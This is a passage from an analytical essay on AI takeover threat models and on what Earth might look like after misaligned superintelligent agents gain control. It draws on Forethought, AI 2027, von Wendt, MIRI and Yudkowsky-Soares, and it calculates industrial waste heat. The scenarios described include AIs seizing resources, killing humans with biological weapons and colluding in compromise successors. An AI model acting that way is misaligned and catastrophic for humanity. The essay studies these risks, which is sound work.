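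At first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching each person through a phone camera and giving advice. Forethought estimates that this could double what each worker produces, that better management could triple the output of firms, and that people moving from office jobs to manual work could double the total again. Together, these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds down to about 10.

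Robots then replace the workers. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself, but a group of factories could, if each made parts for the others' machines. Many early robots might be humanoid, because most existing equipment suits human bodies. Later robots wouldn't have to be, and new factories wouldn't need stairs or door handles. In the last stage, tiny machines do the building, because small things can generally copy themselves faster than large ones.

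Forethought estimates the initial speed of the robot stage in two ways. The first uses American manufacturers, which own buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they add in a year, so factories that only made more factories would double in about two years. Running them day and night under better direction might cut this to one. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the robots would also need new factories, which raises the estimate to about a year. In an appendix Forethought settles on "a few years", so these estimates are only a rough guide.

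The number of robots would probably grow faster as they became easier to make. Suppose it first doubles in a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is roughly how costs have fallen in the economy as a whole. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots. About 100,000 existed in 2025, so reaching that number would take 30 doublings. The first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, and so on, so all 30 would take about six years instead of 30. Forethought acknowledges that a single kind of machine that improved slowly could hold everything else back.

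AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a similar course of events. An AI called Agent-5 instructs workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses in special economic zones, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. The scenario is hardly independent support, since AI 2027 cites Forethought's analysis and largely agrees with it.

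If growth did accelerate like this, the agents would redesign their machines many times within a decade, so we could predict what their industry would look like for only a few years. AI 2027 mentions a possible later form, an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months, with floating factories to process it. An observer in orbit might mistake this industry for a natural algal bloom.

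### Intelligence first, squiggles later

Karl von Wendt's *Prediction* is about what the agents would do with this capacity. He imagines an agent that wants as many squiggles as possible, and so needs the technology to convert matter far beyond the Earth. Better plans might exist, such as travelling faster than light or creating new universes of squiggles. A rival superintelligence might also exist somewhere that could ruin any plan.

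The agent can prepare for all of this by becoming more intelligent, which requires more computing power. It could make squiggles at the same time, but if it started early, it might waste resources on a poor plan. Von Wendt concludes that the agent should keep improving itself until further improvement would lower its chance of making the most squiggles in the time left. That point could be billions of years away. The argument doesn't depend on squiggles, so he expects any uncontrollable AI whose goal has no deadline to turn the Earth into a giant computer first. People would die because the AI removed them, there was no room left, or the Earth became too hot.

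In the comments, one reader argued that intelligence has limited uses, since a human chess master can beat even the cleverest AI if the AI starts with a big enough handicap. The reader therefore expected most of the Earth to become a factory. Von Wendt answered that more computing can always improve performance on some tasks, such as predicting the future. The reader thought that an agent with a simple goal, such as existing for as long as possible, would soon research virtually everything that mattered to it. Von Wendt said such an agent could still never be certain that it had no rivals.

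His answers show that more computing always has some value, but his prediction holds only if it has more value than anything else the agent could do with the same matter. By the resource balance principle, the agent should switch from building computers to building factories as soon as another tonne of steel would be more useful in a factory. Even before that point, a planet devoted to computing would need mines, chip factories and a lot of cooling equipment.

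The same reader warned that more computing material would make it more likely that some part would malfunction and revolt. Von Wendt suggested double-checking everything and building spare capacity, which would take even more computers.

Another reader asked why the agent would be willing to wait, since an agent that discounts the future values a squiggle less the later it is made. Von Wendt replied that the universe is so much bigger than the Earth that even a high discount rate would justify a long delay. How long a delay is justified depends heavily on the rate. If squiggles lost 10 per cent of their value for each year of delay, the agent should be willing to wait up to about 120 years to use the Sun instead of the Earth, because the Sun contains 333,000 times as much matter. Distant galaxies would hardly matter, because a squiggle made in a thousand years would be worth less than 10⁻⁴⁵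 of one made today. An agent like this might spend decades, but not billions of years, building computers.

### When industry gives off as much heat as sunlight

A reader raised the most practical objection, which was that a solid sphere is the worst shape for cooling a computer because it has the least surface for its volume. The reader thought it would make more sense to build the computers from asteroids and put them in orbit around the Sun. Von Wendt replied that he had meant only the Earth's surface. He suggested that the agent could run mainly on the planet's internal heat, and that a Dyson sphere might be best in the long run, with the covered Earth as a step towards it.

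The Earth's internal heat would be a poor main source of energy. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the heat supplied by radioactivity inside the Earth as about 0.074 watts per square metre. Over the whole surface that is about 3.8 × 10¹³ watts, only twice what people use now. An agent could drill for stored heat and extract it faster, but it would have to get rid of that heat at the surface too.

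A simple energy balance gives an idea of how much heat the planet can take. The sunlight it absorbs is

P = S/4 × (1 − A) × area

S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance, 1,360 watts per square metre. We divide by 4 because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. A is the fraction reflected, about 0.3, and the Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. This gives 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of absorbed sunlight. To radiate that much, a black sphere of the same size would need a temperature of 255 K, called the Earth's effective temperature. The real surface averages about 288 K because the atmosphere traps heat.

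If industry released another 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, the planet would have to radiate twice as much. Since radiation grows with the fourth power of temperature, the effective temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), to 303 K. If the atmosphere trapped the same share of heat as now, the surface would average about 342 K, or 69°C.

People used energy at an average rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts in 2022, so industry would have to grow about 5,900-fold to release that much heat. This takes between 12 and 13 doublings. At the 2 per cent a year that has been typical since the Industrial Revolution, it would take about 440 years. At one doubling a year, it would take less than 13. Much of the damage would come sooner, as Balbi and Lingam's model and the thresholds they collected from other research suggest:

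| Heat from industry (watts) | Doublings from today | Average warming | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 9 | 6 K | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 10 | 12 K | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals |
| 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 12 | 42 K | The planet may start to lose its water |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 12.5 | 54 K | Well past that point |

The model leaves out changes to the atmosphere, such as extra water vapour, that would probably make the warming worse.

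These figures apply to energy that would otherwise not have been released, such as the energy in nuclear fuel. Sunlight that already reaches the ground would have warmed the planet anyway, so solar panels add heat mainly by being darker than whatever they cover. Covering the entire Earth with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 K, according to Balbi and Lingam's equations, but the lack of light would kill plants before the heat did.

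*The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that heat and waste from self-copying machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Heat alone could do this only with extremely fast growth. Nine doublings in three months means one every ten days, which is close to the fastest rate Forethought considers possible and much faster than its estimate for the first robot factories. The sea would also slow the warming, since even an extra 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts would take about ten days to heat just its top 70 metres by 1 K. Years seem more plausible than months, unless the agents had Drexler's kind of technology or something better.

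We can predict overheating more confidently than what the machines would look like, because nearly all the energy an agent uses ends up as heat, whatever its goal. But the prediction depends on the agent continuing to expand on the ground. Temperatures that killed people wouldn't necessarily stop the machines. At 400 K, the Earth's whole surface could radiate at most about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is six times the sunlight the Earth absorbs but only one part in 500 million of the Sun's output. An agent that wanted much more power would have to go into space, so the reader was probably right about where most of the computers would end up. Von Wendt could still be right about the Earth, since the agent would start building there.

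### What might be there at the end

The end state is much harder to predict. In the AI 2027 ending where the United States and China keep racing, the robot economy has filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. It spreads factories and solar panels over the prairies and icecaps, and then the AI in charge kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By 2035, rings of satellites made from trillions of tonnes of planetary material circle the Sun, and data centres, laboratories and particle colliders occupy the Earth's surface. Human-like creatures engineered by the AI sit in office-like spaces all day and excitedly approve of its results.

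Agents with many different goals could use the satellites. The laboratories and colliders are there because the authors assume that training left the AI with strong drives to do research and keep learning. If the AI had learned to want something else, Earth could look completely different at the end of the story. Nobody could have predicted the office creatures from instrumental convergence. The authors compare their task to guessing the moves of a much better chess player, and say they aren't particularly attached to this version of events. They wrote it in detail because that forced them to think through how each step could happen.

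Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are less specific about the end state. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why they expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the book's website, they describe microscopic factories that run on sunlight, build themselves out of air and double every hour. These could join into larger structures such as power plants, and an AI could use them to spread its infrastructure across the Earth. They think a superintelligence would probably find technology at least this powerful, but say it might prefer something quicker. The book's takeover story doesn't rely on such machines.

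All of these are means to some further goal. MIRI, where both men work, thinks it is impossible today to predict specifically what a superintelligence would do. In its essay, MIRI compares this to guessing, before humans existed, that they would like ice cream better frozen than melted. But it is confident that most of the possible end states have no room for people. Its forecast is therefore mainly about what would be missing from the planet, and it holds only if the agent would rather use the Earth's resources than leave them alone.

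### Would an agent stop before it had used everything?

An agent that took control might soon have all it wanted. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that some utility functions are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. It also casts doubt on whether the kind of goal-directedness developers want in a product leads to a drive to control the universe. An agent with limited goals might build a few power stations and data centres and leave the rest of Earth recognisable.

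Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to be satisfied with limited resources. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, they argue that an AI with many preferences needs only one that it can't fully satisfy to want the rest of the universe's resources. People can get enough oxygen but still want to keep improving the world. If, for example, each of twenty preferences independently had a 5 per cent chance of being insatiable, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one was. In *It’s Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they add that even people who say they have no grand ambitions might agree to wipe out malaria if a genie made it easy.

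However, the same arithmetic applies to preferences for leaving things alone. If each of the twenty had a 5 per cent chance of favouring the life already on Earth, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. Even a weak preference would be enough if sparing the Earth took very little away from the agent's other goals. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth intercepts only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Leaving a gap in a Dyson shell to let that light through would be like Bernard Arnault giving up $77 of his $170 billion.

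Yudkowsky uses the figure to argue the opposite. Arnault wouldn't give you $77 just because he could easily afford it, and an AI would likewise need a reason to spare us. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that having the Sun's energy wouldn't stop an AI from also taking the energy in living things, since it would gain as long as collecting that energy used less than it supplied. The disagreement is about whether an AI would care about living people at all. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it probably wouldn't. This is their judgement about how training shapes goals, and the sunlight calculation can't settle it.

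A slight interest in people might not save them either. In AI 2027, the AI has such an interest but satisfies it by storing brain scans and keeping its office creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. To keep people alive as they are, an agent would have to leave them sunlight, air, farmland and a tolerable temperature, and would probably have to move its heavy industry off the planet. Earth would then look much as it does today, with the machinery elsewhere in the solar system.

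Developers might also try to satisfy an AI's preferences before it became powerful. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that people could easily accommodate an AI that only wanted its behaviour rewarded. But it also warns that this won't work indefinitely, because such AIs would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

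### Bargains and breakdowns

Several agents might take control together, but von Wendt thinks this couldn't last. People gain from cooperating because they have different skills, he argues, whereas an AI with enough computing power could learn any skill, so it would have no reason to leave some of the computers to a rival. But fighting destroys things that both sides could use. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs avoid a war by designing a successor that serves a compromise between their goals and gradually replacing themselves with it. Once 30 per cent of the chips run the successor, a side that breaks the agreement has to fight the part of its own infrastructure that runs the successor, as well as its rival's infrastructure.

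A bargain like this could greatly change the end state while barely changing how the agents reach it. A diamond maker and a paperclip maker could share power stations and mines, then divide the output. The bargain would help people only if they had something to bargain with. MIRI doubts that they would, because an agent can gain more from replacing a weak partner than from trading with it, much as people replaced horses with cars.

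The agents might also be too inconsistent to carry out any large plan, as the hot mess theory suggests. This is hard to reconcile with a deliberate takeover, since outmanoeuvring every government would require agents to follow a long plan and correct their mistakes. It fits better with a world in which people had handed so much of the economy to AI systems that they could no longer run it themselves, and the systems then began to fail. Those failures could also be deadly, because billions of people depend on electricity, fertiliser and clean water. A visitor could still easily recognise the half-finished data centres and the power lines that led to them.
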